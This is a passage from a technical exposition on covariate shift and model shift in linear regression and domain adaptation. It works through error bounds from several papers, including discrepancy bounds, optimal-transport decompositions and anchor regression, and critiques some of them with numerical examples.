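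The same trace on the source is 2, so extrapolating to the new range multiplies the variance by about seven, to roughly 0.14 with 100 samples and $\sigma^2 = 1$. The variance still shrinks as the sample grows. Ordinary least squares works here even though no target point has a finite importance weight.

What a correct linear model needs is an invertible $\Sigma_S$, meaning that the source inputs vary at least a little in every direction. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove guarantees for a broad class of correct models without any limit on the density ratio. A short argument shows why directions are enough in the linear case. If no target input is longer than 1, then for any coefficient error $v$,

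$$\|v\|^2_{\Sigma_T} \le \|v\|^2 \le \frac{\|v\|^2_{\Sigma_S}}{s_{\min}},$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_S$, the average squared source input in its least variable direction. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) uses this to bound the error on every such target at once. If the excess risk on the source is 0.002 and $s_{\min}$ is 0.1, it is at most 0.02 on any of them.

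The bound becomes infinite when $s_{\min}$ is zero. This happens, for example, when the source hospital treats only adults and the model includes an indicator for being a child. The indicator is always 0 in the source, so even unlimited source data would not determine its coefficient. Buja and colleagues exclude such input distributions from their theory as not "acceptable". If the target hospital treats children, the indicator's coefficient is determined in $\beta_T$ but not in $\beta_S$, so its entry in $\delta$ is also undetermined. One could set the source coefficient equal to the target's and call the change covariate shift, or set it to zero and call the change model shift, and both choices would fit any source data equally well.

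Software will usually return a coefficient for the indicator anyway. Ridge regression and the minimum-norm interpolator both set it to zero, since any other value would make the coefficient vector longer without improving the fit. If the true target coefficient is $c$, a fraction $p$ of target patients are children, and the other coefficients are correct, this estimate adds $pc^2$ to the error.

With a more flexible model, the problem arises at every input value the source lacks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) alternate source and target points along a line, with every source point labelled 0 and every target point labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both populations, so none has two different label distributions. A rule fitted to the source is wrong on nearly all the target, however close together the points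 are. Linearity rules out such patterns by tying the output at each input to the outputs at other inputs. But source data cannot confirm that the relation stays linear outside the source's range, and in the example with $y = x^2$ it did not.

### Two targets with the same inputs

Suppose now that the model is correct, $\Sigma_S$ is invertible, and the analyst has unlimited labelled source data and unlimited target inputs without labels. The analyst then knows $\beta_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ exactly. Consider two possible targets with these same inputs, one with coefficients $\beta_S + g$ and the other with $\beta_S - g$. The available data are identical, so any method must return the same coefficients $b$ for both. The average of its two excess risks is

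$$\tfrac12\|b-\beta_S-g\|^2_{\Sigma_T} + \tfrac12\|b-\beta_S+g\|^2_{\Sigma_T} = \|b-\beta_S\|^2_{\Sigma_T} + g^\top\Sigma_T\,g .$$

The excess risk is therefore at least $g^\top\Sigma_T g$ on at least one of the two targets. Since $g$ can be arbitrarily large, no method can have a finite guarantee without an assumption about $\delta$. A randomized method does no better, because the same inequality applies to its average.

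If the analyst assumes only that $\delta$ has length at most $\gamma$, the smallest achievable worst-case excess risk is $\gamma^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_T$. Using $\beta_S$ unchanged achieves this minimum, so no use of the unlabelled data can improve the guarantee. In the previous section's two-input example, where $\Sigma_T = I$, a limit of $\gamma = 0.3$ gives 0.09, which equals the gap term in that example.

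The two targets need not be far-fetched. Let $y$ be the severity of an illness and $x = y + \text{error}$ a symptom score, with both parts Gaussian, centred on zero and of variance 1 in the source. The score has variance 2, and the best prediction of severity is $0.5x$, with a squared error of 0.5. At the target hospital the score has variance 4. There are at least two explanations:

| | Best slope in target | Error of the source model in target |
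|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Label shift: severity has variance 3 and $p(x\mid y)$ is unchanged | 0.75 | 1.0 |

The target scores have the same Gaussian distribution under both explanations, so we can't tell from the scores alone, however many we have, whether the error has stayed the same or doubled. About 50 labelled target patients would usually be enough to tell.

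This example is a linear version of one in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, where Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) study how to estimate a classifier's accuracy on the target. They prove that, for arbitrary classifiers, this is as hard as finding a better classifier. The accuracy is identifiable only if the assumptions, together with the source distribution and the target inputs, determine the target's $p(y\mid x)$ completely. Their method, which estimates accuracy from the classifier's confidence, was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on a range of benchmarks, but they acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. Good results on past shifts are evidence that an assumption often holds, but the method still depends on that assumption for each new shift.

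### Assumptions about the gap

The most common assumption is $\delta = 0$, which removes the gap term and leaves only the variance. The analyst can estimate the variance without target labels. If the model may be misspecified, the corresponding assumption is that $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* adopts it. This assumption is most credible when the recorded inputs include everything that affects the output and also differs between the populations. Otherwise it can easily fail, as in the frailty example, where comparing the distributions of $x$ would not have revealed the failure.

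A weaker assumption limits the length of $\delta$. Lei and colleagues require $\|\delta\| \le \gamma$ and $\|\beta_T\| \le r$, and also use some labelled target data. The analyst still has to choose $\gamma$, and the length of $\delta$ depends on the units of the inputs. Measuring length of stay in weeks instead of days multiplies its coefficient, and therefore its entry in $\delta$, by seven. A limit on $\delta^\top\Sigma_T\delta$ does not depend on the input units, and it is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the squared error.

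Sparsity means that only a few entries of $\delta$ are nonzero. It suits a case like the rise in the price of dialysis, which leaves most coefficients unchanged. Sparsity alone gives no bound, since one coefficient could change by any amount, but it leaves fewer changes to estimate from a small labelled target sample. It is less plausible when there are hidden variables, because multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the formula of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues will usually spread a change in one hidden variable over the coefficients of many correlated inputs.

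Dharmakeerthi and colleagues use an assumption about the cause of the gap instead of its size. In their model, only the distribution of $e$ changes, so the difference between the two second-moment matrices is

$$\Sigma_T - \Sigma_S = \Delta\big(\mathbb{E}_T[ee^\top] - \mathbb{E}_S[ee^\top]\big)\Delta^\top .$$

Unlabelled target inputs then give information about model shift, because they show which input directions the hidden variable has disturbed. The method searches for directions in which the two matrices agree and fits the source outputs using only those. When the columns of $\Theta$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the best predictor restricted to the directions in $\Theta$ is the same in both populations, whatever the value of $\gamma$. However, this predictor ignores any useful information in the other directions.

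This does not contradict the argument from two targets, because the model excludes one of them by assumption. If that assumption is wrong, the method can miss the shift entirely. In the frailty example, the link between the hidden variable and the recorded input changed, while the variance of $x$ stayed at 1. The second-moment matrices are identical, but the slope still falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

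## Bounds from distances between populations and from worst cases

The formulas for least squares give the target error exactly, but they assume a correct linear model and apply to one estimator. Learning theorists have proved more general bounds, which cover every predictor in a chosen class at once, however the analyst found it. Most have the form

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + \text{distance between inputs} + \text{disagreement between labelling rules}.$$

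The distance between populations represents covariate shift, and the disagreement represents model shift. The earliest such bounds were for classification and are very loose for linear regression. Other results bound the worst error over a set of possible targets instead of the error on a single target.

### A bound with a joint error

Let $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ be the probabilities that a case with inputs $x$ has label 1 in the source and in the target. The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ of a classifier $h$ is the average of $|h(x)-f_S(x)|$ over the source, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the same for the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, start from a simple bound:

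$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_1 + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|\big\}.$$

Here $d_1$ is twice the largest difference between the two populations' probabilities for any set of inputs. Finite samples from arbitrary distributions do not give an accurate estimate of this distance, and it also takes into account sets that could not be the error set of any classifier in the class being used.

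They therefore restrict the distance to a class $H$ of classifiers, and count only the sets on which two members of the class disagree:

$$D_H = \max_{h,h'\in H}\big|\Pr\nolimits_S(h\neq h') - \Pr\nolimits_T(h\neq h')\big| .$$

Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate $D_H$ if the class is not too rich. In practice, analysts approximate such distances by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, much as the Boston researchers did to obtain their weights. The easier the two are to tell apart, the larger the distance. The main bound is then

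$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + D_H + J, \qquad J = \min_{h\in H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the smallest total error $J$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the probability that $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target. That probability differs by at most $D_H$ from the probability that they disagree on the source, which is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

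Model shift enters through the joint error $J$. If the two labelling rules differ at many inputs, no single classifier does well on both populations, and $J$ is large. But $J$ can also be large when the rules are identical and no classifier in $H$ can represent them, so it combines model shift with misspecification. Estimating $J$ requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues assume that $J$ is small. Their example is a spam filter applied to a new user, whose email differs from other people's but who mostly agrees with them on what spam is. This assumption plays the same role as the assumptions about $\delta$ in the previous section, without which no guarantee is possible.

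Even with a small $J$, the bound is often too weak to use. For linear classifiers with 10 inputs, 10,000 unlabelled samples from each population and 95% confidence, the bound adds about 0.6 to allow for error in estimating $D_H$, on a scale where 1 means every prediction is wrong. $D_H$ can also reach its maximum when the shift does no harm. If the source inputs lie between 0 and 1, the target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the classifiers are thresholds, then $D_H = 1$, so the bound is at least 1 and holds for any classifier. Yet if the true rule labels everything above 0.5 as 1, a threshold learned on the source makes no errors on the target.

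### Naming the two shifts separately

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replace the joint error with a term for model shift alone:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tilde D_H + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|\big\},$$

where $\tilde D_H$ is a version of $D_H$ for predictors with outputs between 0 and 1. This combines the last term of the simple bound with a distance that unlabelled samples can estimate. Under pure covariate shift the last term is zero.

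$\varepsilon_S$ and $D_H$ are the parts of the earlier bound that an algorithm can measure without target labels, so many methods transform the inputs to make source and target look alike and then fit a classifier that does well on the source. Zhao and colleagues mainly criticize this approach, and they show by example how it can fail. The source inputs are uniform on $[-1,0]$, with label 1 above $-1/2$, and the target inputs are uniform on $[1,2]$, with label 1 below $3/2$. A classifier that outputs 1 between $-1/2$ and $3/2$ is perfect on both.

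Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both populations uniform on $[0,1]$, so the distance between them is zero. But the labels are now opposite at every point, so any classifier's errors on the two populations add up to 1. The transformation has replaced covariate shift with model shift, which is possible because the distinction between them depends on which inputs the model uses.

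A similar problem arises whenever label 1 is more common in one population than in the other. Suppose that 10% of source cases and 50% of target cases have label 1. If the transformed inputs have the same distribution in both populations, any classifier outputs 1 equally often in both, so its source and target errors add up to at least 0.4. The general theorem of Zhao and colleagues also covers partial alignment, but gives a weaker lower bound of about 0.07 in this example. They also trained a network on handwritten digits from one dataset while aligning its features for those digits with its features for digits from another dataset. Across four such tasks, accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising.

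The same example shows a weakness in the new bound, whose last term can change with how the labeling rules are written even when the data stay the same. Before the transformation, Zhao and colleagues write the source rule as "1 for every $x$ above $-1/2$" and the target rule as "1 for every $x$ below $3/2$". These rules disagree on half of each population, so the last term is $1/2$. But one interval rule fits both populations perfectly, so $J$ is zero for interval classifiers, and writing that rule for both populations makes the last term zero too. For classifiers that output 0 on one interval and 1 elsewhere, $J$ equals the last term under the original rules, because a classifier that outputs 0 only on $[-1,-1/2]$ has a total error of $1/2$. Zhao and colleagues put $J$ at 1 for this class and present the example as a case where their term is smaller.

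### Linear predictors under squared loss

*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends the distance to other losses, including squared error, which can exceed 1, unlike classification error. The extended distance, called the discrepancy, compares the average loss of one predictor against another on the source with the same average on the target, and takes the largest difference over all pairs of predictors in the class. For 0–1 loss it equals $D_H$.

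For linear predictors we can compute it. Let the class consist of all coefficient vectors of length at most $\Lambda$. Under squared loss, the average loss of $b$ against $b'$ on the source is $(b-b')^\top\Sigma_S(b-b')$, and similarly on the target. With $v = b-b'$, the discrepancy is

$$\max_{\|v\|\le 2\Lambda}\big|v^\top(\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S)v\big| = 4\Lambda^2\,\|\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ of a matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue. The factor 4 appears because two vectors of length $\Lambda$ that point in opposite directions are $2\Lambda$ apart.

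This distance has an advantage over $d_1$ because it depends only on second moments, so it is zero when $\Sigma_S = \Sigma_T$, however different the two densities are. Mansour and colleagues point out that the discrepancy can be zero for different distributions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states that, for a bounded loss, a small $d_1$ guarantees a small discrepancy. Mansour and colleagues also suggest weighting the source points to minimize the discrepancy. For linear predictors, this means bringing the weighted second-moment matrix of the source close to that of the target.

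Their general bound needs a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, as absolute error does and squared error does not. The square root of the average squared error does obey it, which is enough to derive a version for linear models. If $b$, $\beta_S$ and $\beta_T$ all have length at most $\Lambda$, then

$$\|b-\beta_T\|^2_{\Sigma_T} \le \big(\|b-\beta_S\|_{\Sigma_S} + \|\delta\|_{\Sigma_S}\big)^2 + 4\Lambda^2\|\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S\| .$$

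The first term in the brackets is the estimation error on the source, the second is the coefficient gap weighted by the source inputs, and the last term is the discrepancy.

In the running example, $\Sigma_S=\operatorname{diag}(1,\,0.1)$ and $\Sigma_T = I$, so the largest eigenvalue of the difference is 0.9. With $\Lambda = 1$, the discrepancy is $4\times 0.9 = 3.6$. The expected excess target risk of least squares with 100 samples is 0.20. The bound is uninformative here, because even a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of at most 1.

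Nearly all of the looseness comes from one step. The exact relation is

$$\|b-\beta_T\|^2_{\Sigma_T} = \|b-\beta_T\|^2_{\Sigma_S} + (b-\beta_T)^\top(\Sigma_T-\Sigma_S)(b-\beta_T).$$

Averaged over the noise, the first term on the right is 0.029 and the second is 0.171. The discrepancy replaces 0.171 with 3.6 because it is computed for the worst pair of predictors, whose squared distance is 4, while the squared distance between the least squares estimate and the target coefficients averages only 0.20. If we knew this average, the same eigenvalue argument would give $0.029 + 0.9\times 0.20 = 0.209$, which is nearly exact. But the average depends on $\delta$, so we cannot compute it from source data and unlabelled target inputs.

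Two other properties make things worse:

- More data does not help. Without a coefficient gap, the excess target risk of least squares in the example is $11/n_S$, which is 0.0011 with 10,000 samples. The discrepancy is still 3.6, because it covers predictors that no sensible fit would return.
- The direction of the shift is lost. If source and target swap their inputs, the discrepancy stays at 3.6, although the expected excess risk is only 0.02. Moving to less variable inputs makes the error smaller, and the absolute value in the definition hides this.

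A bound that holds for every predictor in the class is useful when the analyst knows little about how the model was fitted. For least squares, the formula with $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T\hat\Sigma_S^{-1})$ is much more accurate because it uses what we know about the estimator.

### Pairing source cases with target cases

In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Hongbo Chen and Li Charlie Xia start from the problem with Zhao and colleagues' labelling term. Source data do not determine the relation at inputs that the source lacks, as with the indicator for children in the previous section. If the target has such inputs, $\mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|$ is arbitrary, and no amount of data is enough to estimate it. The other average, $\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|$, has the same problem when the source has inputs that the target lacks.

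Their solution is to compare $y$ at nearby inputs instead of identical ones. Imagine matching each source case with a target case, allowing fractional matches, so that all of both populations is used up. Among all such pairings $\pi$, choose the one that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\|x_S-x_T\| + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(\pi)$ measures how far the pairing is from matching cases at random, and $\eta$ is a small constant. This is entropic optimal transport. When $\eta$ is positive, there is exactly one best pairing. Chen and Xia define:

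- the covariate shift $C$ as the minimum value itself;
- the model shift $M$ as the average, over the best pairing, of the distance between the distribution of $y$ at $x_S$ in the source and the distribution of $y$ at $x_T$ in the target.

The distance between two distributions of $y$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Both definitions make sense even if the populations have no inputs in common. $M$ equals the labelling term of Zhao and colleagues when the populations have the same input distribution, $x$ determines $y$ in each population, and $\eta$ is zero.

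Suppose that the loss changes by at most $L_y$ per unit change in the output and $L_{\hat y}$ per unit change in the prediction, and that the prediction changes by at most $L_h$ per unit change in the inputs. Within a matched pair, the two losses then differ by at most $L_y|y_S-y_T| + L_{\hat y}L_h\|x_S-x_T\|$. Averaging over pairs gives the bound:

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + L_{\hat y}L_h\,C + L_y\,M .$$

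For a linear predictor, $L_h$ is the length of the coefficient vector, leaving out the intercept. Under absolute loss, $L_y = L_{\hat y} = 1$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_T|y-x^\top b| \le \mathbb{E}_S|y-x^\top b| + \|b\|\,C + M .$$

The rate of change of squared loss is twice the size of the prediction error, so no finite constant works unless the errors are bounded. If the errors never exceed 3 in size, both constants are 6. With Gaussian inputs or noise the errors are unbounded, so the bound does not apply to the squared error in the running example.

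$M$ also differs from model shift in the usual sense, because it can be positive when $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both populations. Suppose the source inputs on the earlier curve $y = x^2$ are on $[0,1]$ and the target inputs are on $[1,2]$. Every target input is above every source input, so every pairing has an average distance of $3/2 - 1/2 = 1$, and $C = 1$. The outputs within pairs differ by $7/3 - 1/3 = 2$ on average, so $M = 2$. Two thirds of the measured shift therefore counts as model shift, although the relation is unchanged. For the best source line, $x - 1/6$, the bound on the mean absolute error is about $0.06 + 1 + 2 = 3.06$, and the actual error on the target is 1.

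With the line $y = x$, both $C$ and $M$ equal 1. The correct line has no error on either population, but the bound is 2 because it includes both the movement in $x$ and the movement in $y$, even though the two cancel out along the line.

#### Estimating the two shifts

The obvious estimate of $C$ uses the distance between the two samples, and it is far too large when the inputs have many dimensions. Even two samples from the same distribution are far apart in 20 dimensions, because few points have close neighbours. When $\eta$ is small, this bias shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$ with $N$ samples, so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for it by splitting each sample in half. They take the squared distances between source and target halves, subtract the squared distances between halves of the same population, which are due only to sampling,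 and take a square root at the end. In their simulations with Gaussian inputs, the corrected estimate stayed accurate in every case they tried.

To estimate $M$, they find the best pairing of the sampled inputs and average the difference in output across the pairs. This requires labelled target data, which an analyst could also use to estimate the target error directly, by averaging the model's losses on the target cases. The bound's value is therefore that it divides the error into parts.

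Noise in the output distorts this division. If source and target are identical and the output has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the outputs of two matched cases still differ by at least 1.13 on average, and the method counts that difference as model shift. Chen and Xia prove that this overestimate is at most the sum of the two noise levels. In a simulation with a true shift of 1, the overestimate was 0.14 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.49 when it was 1, and 10.3 when it was 10. Many outputs of interest, such as medical costs, are noisy.

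#### Enzymes, coloured digits and pictures

Chen and Xia applied the method to three datasets, using absolute loss. The first, from a Kaggle competition run by the enzyme company Novozymes, contained about 9,000 mutated proteins from 180 enzyme families. The task was to predict the temperature at which a protein loses its structure, for families not in the training data. Chen and Xia trained a small neural network on 60 families and treated each of the other 120 as a separate target. The estimated bounds were mostly a little above the actual errors and rose with them. Model shift contributed a lot, and they conclude that it is why thousands of participants failed to find a method that worked. This may be right, but their $M$ would also include measurement noise and any effect of pairing proteins with different inputs.

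In ColoredMNIST, a set of 70,000 digit images, the relation between colour and label changes between populations. The predictor was a linear classifier on a network's 128 internal features. The bound followed the test error during training. Two methods that align the features of different populations gave smaller bounds and smaller errors than ordinary training. For PACS, a set of 9,991 pictures in several artistic styles, the classifier used 2,048 features. The bound was much further above the error there but still moved with it.

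They also compared their bound with that of Zhao and colleagues on synthetic data, where they could compute the older bound because they knew both labelling rules everywhere. Their bound was tighter, and the difference grew as the shifts grew. The experiments support using the bound to rank targets or checkpoints, but give less reason to trust its absolute value, particularly with many features.

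### The error of an updated model on the old population

*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) bounds the absolute change in error on a hospital's own patients when the hospital replaces a model trained on their data with one trained on data from another hospital. It assumes pure covariate shift, and the bound has four terms: the difference between training error and true error for the old model, the same difference for the new model, the difference between the two training errors, and the change in the new model's error between the two populations. The last term is at most the Wasserstein distance between the two populations' inputs times the sensitivity of the loss to the inputs.

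They check how the bound behaves on ridge regression with unlimited data. The source inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and identity covariance, the target inputs have mean $\mu$ and the same covariance, and the true coefficients $\beta$ are the same. The Wasserstein distance is then $\|\mu\|$. Without a penalty, both models would recover $\beta$ and nothing would change. With a penalty $\lambda$, the new coefficients differ from the old ones by

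$$\frac{\lambda\,(\mu^\top\beta)}{(1+\lambda)(1+\lambda+\|\mu\|^2)}\,\mu ,$$

which for small shifts grows like $\|\mu\|^2$. The error on the source is a smooth function of the coefficients, so it also changes by an amount of order $\|\mu\|^2$. But Anjidani and colleagues state that it changes in proportion to $\|\mu\|$, and conclude that their bound, which is also proportional to $\|\mu\|$, has the right scaling. This contradicts their own formula for the coefficients.

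With one input, $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a shift of 0.1 changes the source error by about 0.0025 and a shift of 0.2 changes it by about 0.0097, nearly four times as much. The covariate shift penalty only doubles, so the ratio of the bound to the actual change grows without limit as the shift approaches zero. The change is also a decrease in error, because the target inputs are more spread out around zero and the penalty $\lambda$ therefore shrinks the coefficient less. A bound on the absolute change does not show whether the error rises or falls.

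Anjidani and colleagues took an image model trained on photographs and considered 20 replacements, each trained further on sketches. A score built from the bound had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the harm on photographs, and one threshold separated harmful from harmless replacements perfectly. A simple baseline using the model's confidence scored 0.98 out of 1 on the same separation. Since all the replacements used the same two kinds of images, the distance between populations could contribute little to the ranking. The score probably worked because it also includes how much the new model's outputs differ from the old one's.

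### The worst case when inputs move and outputs stay

Distance bounds compare the source with one target and require at least some inputs from that target. Distributionally robust methods need no target data. They fix a set of possible targets around the source and minimize the predictor's worst error over that set.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2019), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, find this worst error exactly for linear regression. Their set contains every population that one can obtain from the source by moving the inputs of each case while keeping its output, as long as the root mean squared distance moved is at most a radius $\rho$. The worst mean squared error of $b$ over this set is

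$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S[(y-x^\top b)^2]} + \rho\,\|b\|\Big)^2 .$$

If a case moves by $u$, its prediction error changes from $y-x^\top b$ to $y-x^\top b-u^\top b$. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, and the root mean square of $u^\top b$ is at most $\rho\|b\|$, so the formula is an upper bound. The bound is attained when each case moves along $b$ in the direction that makes its error larger, by a distance proportional to that error.

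This worst case involves both kinds of shift. Suppose there is one input with variance 1, the true slope is 1, the noise variance is 1, and $b = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$. The worst error is $(1+0.5)^2 = 2.25$. In the population that attains it, half of the noise value has been subtracted from each input. This raises the variance of the inputs from 1 to 1.25, which is covariate shift. It also lowers the best slope from 1 to 0.4, which is model shift, and raises the noise variance around the best line from 1 to 1.8. The gap between $b$ and the best slope adds $0.6^2\times 1.25 = 0.45$ to this noise variance, for a total error of 2.25.

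The set excludes most ordinary covariate shifts. The outputs never move, so every population in the set has the same distribution of $y$ as the source. If the variance of the inputs rose to 1.25 and the slope stayed at 1, the variance of $y$ would rise from 2 to 2.25, and no radius would be large enough to include this target. The error of $b = 1$ on this target would still be 1. Describing this method as protection against covariate shift just because only the inputs move is therefore misleading.

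The predictor with the smallest worst-case error minimizes the root mean squared error plus $\rho\|b\|$. If this predictor is nonzero and does not fit the data perfectly, setting the derivative to zero shows that it satisfies the ridge regression equation, with $\lambda$ equal to $\rho$ times the root mean squared error divided by $\|b\|$. Measuring movement by the largest change in any single input changes the penalty to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which gives the square-root lasso.

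This justifies ridge regression in terms of shift, but the justification depends on which targets the set contains. Moving the inputs the other way in the example raises the best slope to 1.2, yet the error of $b=1$ falls to 0.25 because the noise also shrinks. Within this set, a stronger relation does not increase the source model's error, so the method protects only against weaker ones. As the earlier ridge example showed, shrinkage raises the error when the target coefficients are further from zero than the source coefficients.

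### Anchor regression

A set of targets is more useful if it reflects how populations actually differ. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen, Bühlmann and Peters (2021), in *Anchor regression*, learn this from variation within the source. They assume that the analyst has recorded one or more anchors $A$, which are variables such as the hospital or the year that influence the rest of the system and are not influenced by it. Let $r_b = y-x^\top b$ be the prediction error, and let $\Pi_A r_b$ be the part of it that a linear function of the anchors can predict. With all variables centred at zero, anchor regression minimizes

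$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_b-\Pi_A r_b)^2\big] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Pi_A r_b)^2\big].$$

With $\kappa = 1$ this is least squares. A larger $\kappa$ puts a higher price on errors that vary systematically with the anchors.

The loss equals a worst-case error. Suppose that the inputs, the output and any hidden variables satisfy a fixed system of linear equations, in which the anchors contribute a push $BA$, for some matrix $B$, and the remaining noise is uncorrelated with them. A target replaces $BA$ with another push $s$, also uncorrelated with the noise. The set contains all targets with

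$$\mathbb{E}[ss^\top] \preceq \kappa\, B\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]B^\top,$$

which means that the average squared push in any direction is at most $\kappa$ times what it was in the source. Since the system is linear, the prediction error is a noise part plus a linear function of the push. The noise part has the same mean square in every target, and the mean square of the other part can grow by a factor of at most $\kappa$. Adding the two gives the loss above.

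The push can act on inputs, outputs and hidden variables, so the set can include model shift. Take the earlier example with a hidden variable, $x = e+w$ and $y = x+e+\text{noise}$, where the variance of $e$ rises from 1 to 9 and the best slope from 1.5 to 1.9. Let the noise have variance 1, and suppose that half of the source variance of $e$ comes from a recorded anchor. The anchor part has variance 0.5 in the source and would need variance 8.5 in the target, so $\kappa = 17$ covers this change. The anchor loss for slope $b$ is then

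$$9(2-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1,$$

and its minimum is at exactly 1.9.

| Slope | Squared error, source | Squared error, target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (least squares) | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 1.9 (anchor regression, $\kappa=17$) | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| 2.0 (limit of very large $\kappa$) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Unlike importance weights, anchor regression removes the whole gap of 1.6. It needs no target data, but it raises the error on the source by 0.32.

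The result depends on having an anchor that moves $e$ and on choosing $\kappa$ without knowing the target. It also requires the linear equations to stay the same. One of them changed in the frailty example, so the guarantee does not cover that example for any $\kappa$.

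## Covariate shift with more samples than features

If the linear model is correct and both populations have the same coefficients, the gap term vanishes and only the variance is left. Once $n_S$ is well above $d$, the expected excess target risk of least squares is close to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_S}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{-1}).$$

The excess error on the target falls to zero at rate $1/n_S$, even though the fit uses no target data. Covariate shift changes only the constant. In the running example, the trace is 11, compared with 2 without a shift, so reaching the same error takes 5.5 times as many source samples as target samples.

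An analyst who also has the target's inputs can take them into account during fitting. This gains almost nothing when the sample is large, but it can help a lot when the sample is small or noisy.

### Maximum likelihood on source data

Target inputs without outputs show only which errors in the estimate will increase the target test error most. This is useful if one can accept a larger error in one coefficient to get a smaller error in another. On a large sample, however, least squares already estimates every coefficient about as precisely as the source data allow.

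Ge and colleagues prove this for maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the observed outputs most probable. They measure precision by the Fisher information, the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the true coefficients. Write $J_S$ and $J_T$ for its value under the source and target inputs. If the model is correct and the sample is large enough, then with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$ the excess target risk is at most a constant times

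$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(J_TJ_S^{-1})\,\log(d/\epsilon)}{n_S}.$$

Here $J_S^{-1}$ describes the spread of the estimate, and $J_T$ describes how much that spread increases the loss on the target. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, maximum likelihood is least squares and the Fisher information is $\Sigma/\sigma^2$, so the trace is again $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{-1})$. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) recovers the same rate as a special case of a bound for ridge regression.

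For large samples, no method can keep its expected risk below $\operatorname{tr}(J_TJ_S^{-1})/(50\,n_S)$ for all coefficient vectors in a given ball. This matching lower bound holds even for a method that is given both input distributions exactly. Shimodaira showed in 2000 that unweighted maximum likelihood is best in the limit of large samples, but compared it only with weighted versions of maximum likelihood.

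The general theorem can require a very large sample. Ge and colleagues work out a case with Gaussian inputs that have mean zero and covariance $I$ in the source, and mean $\mu$ and covariance $\omega^2 I$ in the target. The trace is then $\|\mu\|^2 + \omega^2 d$. With 20 features and $\omega = 1$, a mean shift of length 10 raises the trace from 20 to 120, and the theorem applies from roughly 6,400 samples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. This threshold comes from the proof technique. For Gaussian source inputs, the exact formula with $n_S-d-1$ in the denominator gives the expected risk from 22 samples on.

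The extension is more useful for yes-or-no outcomes such as readmission, where no exact formula exists. In the paper's logistic regression example, the source inputs lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, and the target inputs are all shifted by a distance $m$ perpendicular to $\beta$. The shift leaves every true probability unchanged, but the excess risk grows from order $d/n_S$ to order $(d+m^2)/n_S$ because the fitted coefficients are slightly wrong in that direction too.

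### Shrinking the estimate for the worst case

Suppose the analyst knows that $\beta$ has length at most $r$. Lei and colleagues take the least squares estimate $\hat\beta$ and multiply it by a matrix $C$, chosen to minimize the worst-case excess target risk. They prove that the best estimator of this form is also the best among all estimators that are linear in the source outputs. For a given $C$, the worst-case risk is

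$$\max_{\|\beta\|\le r}\|(C-I)\beta\|^2_{\Sigma_T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_S}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_T C\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}C^\top\big).$$

The first term is the bias from shrinking, and the second is the variance that remains.

There is a closed form when $\hat\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ share their eigenvectors. Let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be the source and target variances along eigenvector $i$, and let $c_i$ be the factor by which $C$ multiplies the coefficient there. The worst coefficient vector puts its whole length in the direction with the largest bias, so the risk is

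$$r^2\max_i t_i(1-c_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_S}\sum_i c_i^2\,\frac{t_i}{s_i}.$$

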